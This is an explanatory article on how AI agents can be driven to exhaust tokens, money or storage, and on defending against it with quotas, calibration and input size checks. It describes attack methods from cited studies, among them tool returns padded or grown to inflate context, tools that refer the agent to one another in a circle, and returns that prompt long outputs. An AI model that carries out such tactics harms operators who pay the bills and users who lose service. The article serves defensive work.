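# Resource limits, deduplication and usage monitoring as defences against resource exhaustion in AI agents

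## How an agent can be made to use too much

Resource exhaustion occurs when an AI agent uses more tokens, money, time, computing power or storage than its task needs, until the cost or the loss of service does harm. An attacker or an ordinary bug can cause it. The usual defences are limits on what a task may consume, deduplication (keeping only one copy of repeated content) and usage monitoring. Judging any of them requires some idea of how an agent uses resources.

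An agent is a language model that an ordinary program, called the host, runs in a loop. A user gives the agent a task, such as finding out why a piece of software has stopped working. The model outputs a request to use a tool, for example to search files or run a test. The host carries out the request and adds the tool return, which is whatever content the tool sends back, to the model's input. It then calls the model again, and the model chooses the next step. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the host stops calling it.

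Models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Model providers usually charge by the token, and more for output than for input. A model's context is everything it reads in one call: instructions, tool descriptions, the user's task, earlier messages and earlier tool returns. The model retains nothing between calls, so it has to read the earlier material again each time. Some hosts rebuild and send the whole conversation, while others leave the history with the provider. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Billable State* that either design can add old tool returns to the input billed in later calls.

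### Why the cost outruns the number of steps

Take a session that starts with P tokens of input and makes N model calls. Suppose that every tool return adds T tokens and that the host keeps them all. The first call reads P tokens, the next one P + T, the one after that P + 2T, and call number n reads P + (n − 1)T. Over all N calls the total input is

N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The P term grows in proportion to the number of calls, while the T term grows roughly with its square, because each call's input includes all the earlier returns as well as the newest one.

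With P = 2,000, T = 1,000 and N = 20, the starting input accounts for 40,000 tokens and the returns for 190,000, for a total of 230,000. No single call looks large; the last one has 21,000 input tokens. If the session runs to 40 calls, the total rises to 860,000, nearly four times as much for twice the calls. If the host passed on only the latest return each time, the 20 calls would use 59,000 input tokens in total.

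A long return adds more tokens the earlier it comes in a session, because the model rereads it on each later call. In the 20-call session, the model reads the first return 19 times, so if that return is 10,000 tokens long instead of 1,000, it adds 171,000 tokens to the total. The same excess in the last return that the model reads adds only 9,000. An attacker who can place one long return therefore wants it early, and a size limit saves the most tokens on early returns.

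The formula leaves out the model's own messages, which hosts normally also keep, so real sessions grow somewhat faster than this. Caching lowers the cost curve, because many providers charge less for input that repeats the beginning of a recent call, but the curve still bends upward.

All of this is normal behaviour. An agent that is debugging a program needs the results of the tests it has already run, so the host keeps them. The model is also poorly placed to limit its own usage. According to Zhang and colleagues, tool selection depends on the local state of the task, whereas total usage is a host-level quantity. Without an explicit signal from the host, they argue, the model favours whatever looks like progress.

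### The routes to exhaustion

An attacker or a bug can raise P, T or N, or make the model write more than it needs to. Two other causes, growing stores and stolen credentials, lie outside any single session. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives a rough idea of what turns up in ordinary use. It catalogues 110 entries from the public issue trackers of agent frameworks (the software libraries developers use to build hosts) and sorts them into eight mechanisms.

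Oversized input raises P. A user who attaches a 100,000-token document to a 20-call task pays for two million tokens from the document alone. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the security organisation OWASP, describes deliberate versions of this: floods of inputs of varying length, or a stream of inputs longer than the model's context can hold. Images make it easy to do by accident. Khan records a case in which a single picture encoded as text produced a 31-fold overflow of the context.

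In the formula, T is the content that the host keeps and the provider bills again. Khan classifies 13 entries as context growth. In the most extreme case, a component that used a model to monitor the agent's run consumed up to two million tokens in one call, making monitoring the main expense.

Loops and retries raise N and form the largest group in the catalogue, with 27 entries from 12 frameworks. Typically, a tool keeps failing, the agent keeps retrying, and no part of the host counts the attempts. An attacker who controls the tool can cause this deliberately, and *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes repeated errors and timeouts from a manipulated tool among the attacks it defends against. *Overthinking*, an earlier paper that Zhang and colleagues cite, measured up to 142 times the normal token use when tools referred the agent to one another in a circle.

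An agent can also multiply its usage by splitting a task among sub-agents, which is called fan-out. Ten sub-agents, each running a 20-call session like the one above, use 2.3 million tokens in total. In the 11 fan-out entries in Khan, sub-agents also exceed a shared budget because several check it at the same moment, before any of them has recorded its usage, so every check passes.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens at most providers, and output can be sent back as input if the host keeps it. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Beyond Max Tokens*, another earlier paper, reports up to 658 times the output of a normal run. Chen and colleagues appear to give the same figure as an increase in cost per query, which is a different quantity, so the figure is best read as several hundredfold in the worst case.

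Saved memories, files, caches and logs outlast the step that produced them, so they accumulate across sessions and take up space. If the host loads saved memories into each new session, they also raise P for every later task. Khan lists 13 entries from five frameworks under storage.

The crudest method is to use stolen credentials. A thief with the victim's access key can make calls directly on the victim's account, and the limits in the victim's host have no effect because the calls don't pass through it.

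These routes, together with six entries on images and other media, account for 70 of Khan's 110 entries. The other 40 involve faults in the tools for tracking and limiting use. In 22 of them, cost figures are missing or wrong. In 12, the framework has no budget feature or an inadequate one, and in 6 it silently drops settings meant for the provider. Someone who sets a limit without checking that it reached the provider may have this last problem and not know it.

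### Attack or accident, large bill or lost service

The arithmetic is the same whether a bug or an attacker caused the growth, but the cause matters when designing a limit. A bug tends to repeat itself, and a developer can remove it once someone has reported it. Khan found fixes that arrived within a day or two, but none that came before at least one user had paid. An attacker can change tactics. Of the six attacks that Zhang and colleagues built, one keeps its returns small until the session looks established. Another grows a little after each further tool call, since another call suggests that it is still under the limit.

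In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, an attacker can make an agent use too many resources by controlling only the content returned by one remote tool that the agent already uses. The attacker has no password, no access to the victim's files and no influence over the model or its provider.

Resource exhaustion that runs up the victim's charges is called denial of wallet, by analogy with denial of service, which makes a system slow or unavailable. The term comes from serverless computing, where customers also pay by use. A company that runs a model on its own hardware is not billed per token, but an attack makes its other users wait. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which such attacks occupied 35–74% of the graphics-card memory that holds the contexts of running requests.

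An attack on a paid service can run up a growing bill if spending isn't capped. A cap limits the bill, but the attacker can then use up the budget and stop the legitimate task halfway. Anyone who sets a hard limit is therefore trading a smaller possible bill for a greater risk of interruption, and a limit that is too tight lets an attacker stop the task with little extra usage.

An agent can also finish its task normally while using more resources than it needs. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful when this happens, since the excess use is itself a harm. An operator who watches only the completion rate would miss the attack.

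### Why counting requests is not enough

Many services limit how many requests a user may make per minute. Suppose the limit is 60 and an agent makes one model call every ten seconds, which is a tenth of the allowed rate. As before, it starts with 2,000 tokens and keeps each 1,000-token return in its context. After 100 calls, which take less than 17 minutes, the session has used 5.15 million input tokens. A person who asked the same model 100 separate questions of 2,000 tokens each would have used 200,000, but a request counter would show 100 in both cases.

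Inspecting requests one at a time doesn't help much either. Many tools declare a schema, which describes the fields a return must contain, and hosts can check returns against it. But each 1,000-token return in this session can fit its schema and still prompt another unnecessary call. The last call reads 101,000 tokens, which is long but not unusual for an agent that has been working for a quarter of an hour. The running total is abnormally high for the task, but a host can detect this only if it tracks the total across calls.

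Fan-out makes the request counter even less informative. A counter at the application's entrance records one user request, however many model calls and sub-agents that request triggers. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison of two editions of OWASP's list by the security firm Citadelo, gives this as one reason why traditional request limits fail when used alone.

OWASP has changed its advice accordingly. Its 2025 text recommended limits on the number of requests and the size of inputs, along with timeouts and monitoring. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition recommends cost controls that take tokens into account, spending caps, and circuit breakers that automatically halt an agent when, for instance, it keeps looping.

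### How common it is

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often agents exhaust resources. Khan notes that no one has published a representative census of agent deployments, and the available evidence is a catalogue of bug reports, a vendor survey and a ranking based mostly on expert votes.

The catalogue is the most solid of these. Khan classes 63 of its 110 entries as confirmed incidents in production, from 21 projects between 2023 and early 2026. The other 47 are mostly requests for a budget feature or admissions by maintainers that one is missing. The reported sums are moderate. The largest is one user's loss of about $2,150, and a user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code spent $235 in four days.

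Khan searched popular open-source projects for keywords such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". This method favours finding problems, so Khan claims only that the problem recurs and gives no incidence rate. A check of 20 projects chosen by popularity, without the keywords, found candidate cases in 12, though only one person coded the results. The study included no closed commercial products.

The labels also vary in quality. Two people who classified the entries independently agreed well on the type of case (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.84), but much less on the eight mechanisms (0.44). It is therefore fair to conclude from the catalogue that retry loops are the most frequent mechanism, but the exact count of 27 out of 110 is less reliable than it looks. The figure of 63 also depends on an editorial grouping that can't be reproduced from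 any single column of the published data.

In a survey by Cognizant (2026), a consultancy, 97% of organisations said they had had an agent session escalate beyond its expected cost or activity. Cognizant surveyed 250 senior managers of technology spending in the United States, the United Kingdom and India in August and September 2026, all at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. One session that ran longer than somebody expected is enough for a yes, and almost any company that uses agents at scale will have had one. The 36% who reported a material effect on budget or operations are a more informative figure. Only 32% had loop breakers, which stop an agent that keeps repeating itself, making these the least used safeguard in the survey. Cognizant sells a product for controlling such costs and promotes it on the same page, so an independent survey might well produce lower figures.

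In August 2026 OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its ten most critical risks for applications built on language models. "Unbounded consumption", its term for uncontrolled use of a model, rose from tenth place to sixth, the largest climb on the list. For the first time, OWASP checked its experts' vote against a record of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that the vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and that the vote and the record differed sharply on prompt injection (hidden instructions that redirect a model) and misinformation. This suggests that unbounded consumption rose more because practitioners are concerned about cost than because recorded cases surged, though the ranking alone isn't enough to confirm this.

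All eight mechanisms in the catalogue are faults or omissions, not attacks. The evidence on deliberate attacks comes mainly from laboratories. *AgentDoS*, a study that Zhang and colleagues cite, used automated testing to find 36 resource-exhaustion vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents. This finding does not show how often anyone exploits such vulnerabilities.

### Two test beds for the defences

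Two preprints from 2026 supply much of what is known about how well the controls work against attack.

Zhang and colleagues built DoW-Bench, a test bed that offers an agent an ordinary-looking tool controlled by the attacker, starts a fresh session with a trigger of 2 to 10 tokens, and records the tokens and tool calls of every turn. The core data come from 243 runs, including benign ones, on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B. Most of these are well behind the current frontier, so the newest models might respond differently to the same tool outputs. The main measure is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call, which would be 115 for the 20-call example above. The highest value in the runs was 14,293, but a very small first call inflates this ratio, and the most expensive session cost $3.40 at list prices.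 The team also reran tasks under different rules for keeping history and replayed recorded attacks against a set of limits in the host.

Chen and colleagues propose a framework, Bounded Autonomy, in which the host divides a task into a fixed graph of subtasks and checks for itself that each one is complete before the next may start. Each subtask gets one token budget, which retries don't renew. All model and tool calls go through a gateway that enforces the budget, and an interrupted subtask can draw only on a separate, finite pool for recovery. They tested the framework on benign workflows and under attack, counting the input and output tokens of every model call, including auxiliary and recovery calls. The design assumes that nobody has compromised the host or the gateway, and that the host can check the underlying business system to see whether, for example, an order went through. A company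 that runs its own order database can meet the second condition, but there is often no such record to consult for open-ended research or programming.

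## Setting quotas from the intended use

A quota that suits one agent can be useless for another. The loosest of the three settings that Zhang and colleagues tried in DoW-Bench allows 200,000 input tokens per session, which is plenty for looking up a document, but repairing software takes far more. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models work on 500 reported faults in open-source programs. Two of the models, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. A limit of 200,000 would have stopped an average run by either model long before the end. Zhang and colleagues advise against copying their settings.

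The operator (whoever runs and pays for the agent) can base quotas on the work the agent is meant to do. To do this, the operator lists the kinds of task, records ordinary runs of each, chooses the units to count, and uses the records to set a limit for each kind of task. The operator then adds caps per session, user and organisation, since many tasks can each stay within their limit and still add up to a large bill.

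### Recording normal use

The list of tasks should separate those that use different amounts of tokens. Chen and colleagues tested customer-service agents in several domains. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, an ordinary telecom task used 277,000 tokens on average, compared with 93,000 for a retail task. A single limit for both would have to be high enough for telecom tasks, which would let an attacker in the retail system use about three times as many tokens as a retail task needs. The team therefore calibrated each combination of model and domain separately.

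Recorded usage is a better basis for a quota than an estimate. In a study by Bai and colleagues, expert ratings of how long each repair would take a professional developer were a weak guide to token use (Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Of the tasks rated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

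The agent's own estimate is no better. When Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the task and predict its usage before starting, the correlation with actual usage never exceeded 0.39, and every model guessed too low. *BAGEN* (2026), a test of five frontier models in four environments, likewise found that the models' budget estimates tended to be optimistic and that they recognised failure late. Newer models may estimate better, but the host should still set the limit, because an agent setting its own quota would do so after reading material that an attacker may have written.

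For each benign run, the host can log the input, cached and output tokens of every call, the number of model and tool calls, the elapsed time, the data left behind, and whether the task succeeded. One run per task is too few because token use varies between runs. Bai and colleagues ran every task four times with each model, and the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. The variation was greatest on the tasks that used the most tokens, which determine where an upper limit falls.

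Failed runs need to be considered separately, because a quota that treats them as normal demand will allow a lot of pointless searching. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight failed than on the 230 that they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

### Choosing the units

No single unit covers every route to exhaustion.

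| Unit | What a limit in this unit can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Growing contexts, long outputs, loops of model calls | Tool work that uses no model; an expensive mix of tokens |
| Money | Overspending, whatever mix of models and tokens causes it | Waste on the operator's own hardware or on a free plan |
| Calls | Retry loops, fan-out, repeated use of paid tools | A few very large calls |
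| Time | Stalled tools, sessions that never end | Fast, expensive sessions; sub-agents working in parallel |
| Storage | Memories, files and logs that pile up across sessions | Anything the agent uses and then discards |

A token's price depends on its kind, so limits on tokens and on money are not interchangeable. At the rates Zhang and colleagues used for the model Mistral Small 4, a million tokens cost $0.15 as fresh input, $0.015 as cached input and $0.60 as output, so the same token count can differ fortyfold in price. The savings from caching also vary by provider. In 20 sessions on each service, caching cut the bill by 50.2% at Mistral and by 0.9% at Groq. A money limit calibrated on sessions with a well-filled cache may therefore interrupt the same tasks when the cache is empty.

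A spending limit also has no effect where usage is free. In the cost analysis by Zhang and colleagues, only 69 of the 221 attack sessions ran on services with a list price above zero. A spending counter would have stayed at zero in the other 152.

A token budget doesn't limit how many tool calls an agent makes, because a call such as a company database search may use no model tokens until the host adds the result to the context. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their token budgets with caps of 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds per run. A workable minimum is one quota unit that tracks cost, such as tokens, and another that tracks activity outside the model, such as tool calls.

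The period a quota covers also matters. Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack with sessions in a burst and with sessions spread out. Each session cost about $0.0032 either way, but spending per minute was $0.116 in the burst and $0.010 when spread out. An operator who sets a per-minute quota would therefore need a second quota over a longer period to limit the slower version. Storage is an amount held rather than a rate of use, so the operator has to cap the total and decide what to delete when it is full.

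### From recorded runs to a limit

The simplest rule is to set the quota at the largest normal run plus a margin. Chen and colleagues use a more careful version to set each subtask's token budget. They start with how their host counts tokens against that budget. Before a model call, the host reserves enough tokens for the whole input and the longest permitted output, and afterwards it releases those the call didn't use. The budget must therefore cover the reservations as well as the tokens actually used.

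Suppose that a call may produce at most 4,000 output tokens and that a run consists of three calls:

| Call | Input | Reserved | Used | Used before this call | Used before + reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 7,500 | 4,100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 5,100 | 9,100 | 5,400 | 6,600 | 15,700 |

The run uses 12,000 tokens in total, but a budget of 12,000 would have stopped it before the third call, when it needed 15,700. Chen and colleagues define a run's demand as the larger of these two numbers. If call j uses c_j tokens and reserves q_j, then

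demand = max( c_1 + … + c_m , max over j of (c_1 + … + c_(j−1) + q_j) )

where m is the number of calls. As long as no call uses more than its reservation, the second term is always at least as large as the first.

In short tasks, the reservation can be much larger than the actual usage. Chen and colleagues allowed Qwen up to 16,000 output tokens per call, but in their smallest domain it used an average of 3,400 tokens per task under the framework. Any budget that admits even one call in that domain is therefore more than four times what the average task uses. Lowering the maximum output would tighten such a quota more than refining the statistics could.

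The next step is to reduce each training task to one number, the highest demand among its subtasks, so that the error rate applies to whole tasks rather than to subtasks. If a task had ten subtasks, each with an independent 5% risk of interruption, the task would have about a 40% chance of being interrupted at least once.

The method then takes a high quantile of these numbers as a baseline. Chen and colleagues use the 95% quantile, the smallest value that covers at least 95% of the training tasks. A baseline fitted to past tasks tends to be too low for new ones, so they correct it with held-out errors. They split the tasks into five groups, compute a baseline from four of them, and subtract it from the demand of each task in the group left out. A positive error means that the baseline was too low for that task. After doing this for every group, they sort all n errors from smallest to largest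 and take the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and α is the share of tasks that the operator is prepared to see exceed the limit, in their case 0.05. They add this error to a baseline computed from all the tasks, and then add a margin of 2%. If the first call's reservation is larger than the corrected baseline, the budget is that reservation plus 2%.

Suppose 20 tasks, each with one subtask, have demands of 12, 13, 14, 14, 15, 16, 16, 17, 18, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 25, 27, 30, 34 and 48, in thousands of tokens. The 95% quantile is the 19th value, 34. Suppose also that the tasks at 34 and 48 fall into different groups. When the group containing 48 is left out, the baseline from the other 16 tasks is 34, so the error for the largest task is 48 − 34 = 14. All other errors are zero or negative. The correction is the error at position ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, which is the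 largest error, 14. The corrected baseline is 34 + 14 = 48, and adding the margin gives a budget of 48,960 tokens.

With so few tasks, the method sets the budget at the largest recorded demand plus 2%. The budget depends heavily on the task with that demand. Without it, 19 tasks remain, the baseline is still 34, the largest held-out error is 4, and the budget is 38,760. The host would then interrupt a legitimate task with a demand of 48,000.

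Nineteen is also the smallest number of tasks with which the calculation works at α = 0.05. The position can't exceed n, which requires (n + 1) × 0.95 ≤ n, so n ≥ 19. With 18 tasks the formula gives ⌈18.05⌉ = 19, but there is no 19th error. With 19 to 38 tasks, it selects the largest error. With 39, it selects the second largest, so one extreme run no longer determines the limit.

By this standard, some of the training sets in Chen and colleagues are small. The airline domain has 23 tasks, so its budget rests on the single largest error. The smallest domain has three tasks, too few for the rule to yield a correction, and the paper doesn't explain how its budget was set. Failures raise the number of tasks needed, because a training task that the agent leaves incomplete counts as an infinite error. One such failure among the 23 airline tasks, or two among the 58 banking tasks, would make calibration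 impossible for that domain. Without the framework, the agent succeeded on only 45% of the banking test tasks. An agent can complete the required steps and still fail the task overall, so there may have been fewer incomplete tasks in training than this rate suggests, but the paper gives no count.

Chen and colleagues state that their correction provides no finite-sample guarantee, so setting α to 0.05 does not ensure that at most 5% of new tasks will exceed the limit. The position formula comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that can give such a guarantee if future tasks resemble past ones and the errors are measured against the same baseline that the operator will use. Here, the errors are measured against five other baselines, each computed from part of the data. The 5% rate is best treated as a target to check against new benign runs.

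### Recalibrating once limits are in force

Once a quota takes effect, usage records no longer show how much the tasks that exceed it need. If the host stops a run at 50,000 tokens, the record shows only that the task needed more than 50,000. If the operator discards such runs as incomplete, no recorded demand can exceed the current limit, and each recalibration will seem to confirm that the limit is high enough.

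*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) addresses the closely related problem of predicting, before each task, an upper bound on the number of interactions the agent will need to succeed. The bound rises after a run that exceeds it and falls after a run that stays within it. When a run stops early, there is no way to tell whether the bound was right. Counting every stopped run as an overrun makes the bounds too loose, but ignoring the stopped runs that would have exceeded the bound makes them too tight.

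One solution is to continue a random selection of stopped runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment where the agent can do no harm. If each run had a one-in-four chance of selection, each overrun found this way counts as four, to account for overruns in the runs that weren't continued. The complete method also uses a model's estimates for the runs it doesn't continue, and it concentrates the testing budget where the information is most useful. In tests on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, it came closer to the intended coverage than weighting alone, with tighter bounds.

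Lotan and colleagues study efficiency and do not consider an attacker. An attacker can gradually raise a limit that follows recent usage by inflating many sessions a little at a time. Chen and colleagues avoid this by fixing their estimates before deployment, but the estimates then go out of date. An operator could combine the two approaches by collecting new data continuously but changing the quota only after somebody has checked the runs behind the change.

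### Whether a money limit separates attacks from normal use

If normal sessions cost little and attacks cost a lot, a simple spending limit would provide most of the protection needed. The sessions for which Zhang and colleagues could calculate a price support this at first sight.

| Type of session | Priced sessions | Mean cost | Highest cost | Above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 |
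| Constant padding in every return | 16 | $1.434 | $3.404 | 14 |
| Padding in changing formats | 14 | $1.182 | $2.994 | 12 |
| Tools that refer to one another | 3 | $0.475 | $1.066 | 2 |
| Small returns first, large ones later | 19 | $0.526 | $0.715 | 17 |
| Returns that prompt long outputs | 3 | $0.290 | $0.808 | 1 |
| Returns that grow while the agent continues | 14 | $0.342 | $1.368 | 5 |
| All attacks | 69 | $0.820 | $3.404 | 51 |

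The average attack session cost over 30 times as much as the most expensive benign one. A limit of $0.10, four times the benign maximum, would have cut off 51 of the 69 attacks. The other 18 stayed below it, including nine whose returns grow as the agent continues. The limit would still have capped the cost of each of those sessions at about ten cents, but it would not have detected the attacks.

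The evidence from benign sessions is much weaker. None of the nine sessions overran, but this is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true overrun rate of up to 28%, assuming the nine are a random sample of the intended use. Other experiments by the same team suggest that they are not. In a trial of 24 longer legitimate workflows on Mistral Small 4, a fixed cap of $0.10 stopped nine workflows before they were complete. Sessions in which the host released more money after verified progress cost $0.113 on average, more than four times as much as the most expensive of the nine benign sessions.

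The cap's effect in that trial also seemed to depend on caching. Of the 12 workflows that ran under the fixed cap first, when the cache was probably cold, 4 succeeded, compared with 9 of the 12 that ran under it second. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, and the groups are small, but the difference is consistent with the pricing.

Another test compared attacks with benign sessions of the same length, each with four model turns and four tool calls. The attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the benign sessions, so one type was cheaper than legitimate work. The large gap in the table therefore comes largely from attacks that prolonged their sessions, and a money limit mainly separates long, heavy sessions from short ones. Such a limit detects attacks well when the task is naturally short. For long workflows it can still cap the loss, but a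 session that reaches the cap may well be legitimate.

### How tight to make the limit

A hypothetical service with 10,000 sessions a day, at the benign average of $0.014 each, normally costs $140 a day. With a limit of $0.10 per session, the worst possible day costs roughly $1,000. A limit of $0.03 reduces that to $300. But if the tighter limit interrupts 2% of legitimate sessions, 200 users lose their work every day, even when there is no attack. The tighter limit makes sense if attacks are frequent, or if an interruption only makes a user repeat a question. The looser limit is probably cheaper overall if the agent might stop halfway through changing an order.

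Some evidence suggests that cutting off the most expensive runs loses less than expected. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the costlier runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files again. But some of the expensive runs succeeded, and a limit would have lost those successes along with the money already spent on them.

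A more adaptable limit might change as the run progresses. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts how many tokens an agent still needs and updates the forecast as calls complete, without asking a language model for an estimate. The forecast could warn an operator early that a session is likely to reach its quota. Raising the quota automatically to match the forecast would be risky, because an attack that lengthens the session could also raise the forecast.

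A more basic objection is that past use does not define legitimate use. The records include waste, such as unnoticed retry loops, and leave out anything users haven't tried yet. They also go out of date when the operator changes the model, since models differed by 1.5 million tokens on the same repairs. Spending also varies widely between organisations. In June 2026, the Indian business newspaper Mint cited figures from Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards. The 1% of Ramp's clients that spent most on AI per employee paid an average of about $7,450 per person a month, while the median client paid $11.

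Calibration can't settle the quota alone, because recorded runs only show what the present system consumes when it works. The operator must also decide how much a finished task is worth to the business, which can justify a limit well above the recorded usage or rule out a kind of task altogether. For a new kind of task without records, the operator can begin with a generous limit per run, a low cap on the combined usage of all such runs, and someone to review each interruption. A few dozen finished tasks provide enough data to calibrate.

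### Caps for sessions, users and organisations

A per-task limit doesn't restrict the number of tasks. A session cap limits the total usage of a user who starts one task after another in the same conversation, and it should include usage by any sub-agents. A user cap limits usage across sessions and prevents one compromised account from using up everyone else's allowance. The organisation's cap can be lower than the sum of the user caps, since few people reach theirs, but several heavy users can then exhaust it together.

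Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the authority to set these limits. The model provider enforces an outer ceiling on the account, the company allocates budgets to applications and workflows, and individual users may set tighter limits for their own tasks. The host applies the tightest limit in force, so someone at a lower level can reduce an inherited allowance but can't increase it.

Uber limits each employee to $1,500 of token spending a month on each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed the figure in June 2026. The cap applies only to coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, and spending on one tool doesn't count towards the limit for another, so an employee who uses two can spend $3,000 a month.

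Mint reports that Uber had used up its annual AI budget by April. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, finds this unsurprising because the company would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Legitimate use outgrew a budget based on earlier, lower use, and nothing in these accounts suggests an attack or a fault.

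A monthly cap of $1,500 is a coarse defence against resource exhaustion. It would take about 440 of the most expensive attack sessions in the priced sample to reach it, but a single runaway agent could use it up in a night or two and leave the employee without the tool until the next month. Adding a daily cap of $150 would still allow for days of heavy use, and it would limit the loss from one night to a tenth of the monthly allowance.

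## Checking inputs and limiting their size

A quota limits what a whole task may use, but one oversized item can consume most of that quota. The 20-call session from the first section uses 230,000 input tokens when every tool return is 1,000 tokens long. If the first return is 30,000 tokens long, the model processes the extra 29,000 on each of the 19 later calls, which adds 551,000 tokens and more than triples the total. If the host caps every return at 2,000 tokens, the same return adds only 19,000.

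Large items can also do harm before a model reads them. In one scenario OWASP describes, an attacker submits a very large text that overloads the application's memory and processor, possibly crashing it. A token quota wouldn't detect this, so the host has to check items as they arrive.

### The order of the checks

An agent receives user messages, uploaded files and tool outputs. The same sequence of checks works for all three, although a short typed message will easily pass most of them. Each check uses few resources compared with the step that follows it.

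| Check | What the host examines | Costlier step that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Type and schema | Whether the task needs this kind of item, and which schema applies | Receiving the whole item |
| Size in bytes | A running count as the item arrives | Holding it in memory and unpacking it |
| Size after decompression | A running count as the host unpacks it | Parsing it |
| Nesting and item counts | The depth of the structure and the number of entries | Checking every field and processing every entry |
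| Size in tokens | The text as the model would read it | A model call, and every later call that repeats the text |

The first check removes content that the task never needs, such as a video sent to an agent that answers questions about invoices. A file's name is weak evidence of its type because the sender chooses it, but the first few bytes identify most formats. For a tool return, the host also looks up the tool's declared schema. It can compare individual fields with the schema only after parsing the return, so that comparison must wait until the size checks are complete.

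The host should count bytes as it receives an item and stop at the limit, since the sender may state a false length or none. It should do the same when unpacking compressed files, because common formats can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 5-megabyte upload could expand to 5 gigabytes. Modern Word and Excel files are compressed archives, so an agent that accepts them needs this check too.

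A file that is small after unpacking can still cause a lot of work. Many parsers use more memory for each level of nesting, and a deep enough structure can crash them. A 2-megabyte list can hold several hundred thousand short entries. If the application looks up each one in a database, the lookups will take far more work than reading the list.

The host counts tokens last because it needs the finished text. A PDF, for example, has no meaningful token count until the host has decided whether to pass it on as extracted text or as page images.

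### Why bytes are a poor proxy for tokens

English prose averages about four bytes per token, but the ratio varies with the content. Random strings such as keys and checksums use more tokens for the same number of bytes. In many non-Latin scripts each character takes three bytes, and the number of tokens depends on the model. Providers generally charge for images by their dimensions, so compressing an image more heavily shrinks the file but doesn't lower the bill.

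In the tokenizers that most current models use, each token covers at least one byte, so a plain text can't have more tokens than bytes, apart from a few markers that the provider adds. Khan compared two ways of estimating a call's size before sending it. A fixed formula reserved too little when the prompt included tool descriptions. With an estimate based on the byte length of the whole message, the offending call was refused before any money was spent.

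That bound is about four times too high for English, so a host that relied on it alone would reject many legitimate inputs. The host can instead accept any text whose byte count is below the token limit and run the tokenizer only on longer texts. It still needs a separate byte limit to protect its own memory and network capacity. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed runtime for agents, budgets the bytes sent to and received from tools separately from model tokens.

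### Choosing a cap

Most tool returns are short, at least in programming. *TurnCost* (2026) analysed 56,164 of them from 600 coding runs, which paired each of two open-weight models with each of two host programs. Depending on the pairing, the median return was 118 to 286 tokens long, the 90th percentile was 749 to 1,258 tokens, and the longest return was 12,854 to 33,494 tokens. A cap of 2,000 tokens would therefore have left over 90% of the returns intact.

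The true share of long returns may be higher, because the data set excluded runs that had reached their step limit, such as those in which an agent rereads a long log until it runs out of steps. Other tools return much more. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, studied a program that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. They found that 28% of requests for the changes in a code review, and 37% of requests for lists of large work items, returned more than 8,000 tokens. A separate cap for each tool, based on benign runs as with quotas, makes more sense than a single cap, which would be too loose for file searches or too tight for code reviews.

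A size cap protects against unusually long returns but saves little on ordinary ones. In *TurnCost*, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost between runs, and the average size of returns accounted for 4%. The 84% is partly a result of how cost is calculated, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. Caching also reduces the cost of a long return. At the Mistral Small 4 prices given earlier, the extra 551,000 tokens would cost about 8.3 cents without a cache and 1.2 cents if every reading after the first came from the cache.

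### What to do with an oversized item

The host can reject an oversized item, truncate it, divide it into pages, or store it and give the model a reference.

Rejecting oversized input works well for messages and uploads, because the user can send something shorter or say which part matters. It is riskier for tool returns, because the tool may already have acted. If the host discards a payment confirmation because the attached receipt is too long, the model may treat the payment as failed and repeat it. The host should keep at least the status and the transaction number.

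Truncation is simple, but whatever the host cuts is lost. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes a host that shows the beginning and end of a long output, with a notice of its full size in between. This usually preserves error messages, which many programs print last. But suppose a purchasing system returns 300 order lines, with a note in the middle that the manager has approved only the first ten and that someone still has to cancel a duplicate order. Truncation would remove both a limit on the agent's permission and an unfinished obligation. Tools should put such information in short, separate fields that the host never cuts. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for hosts, warns of a similar failure when hosts clear old tool outputs that contain decisions, or clear old outputs without telling anyone.

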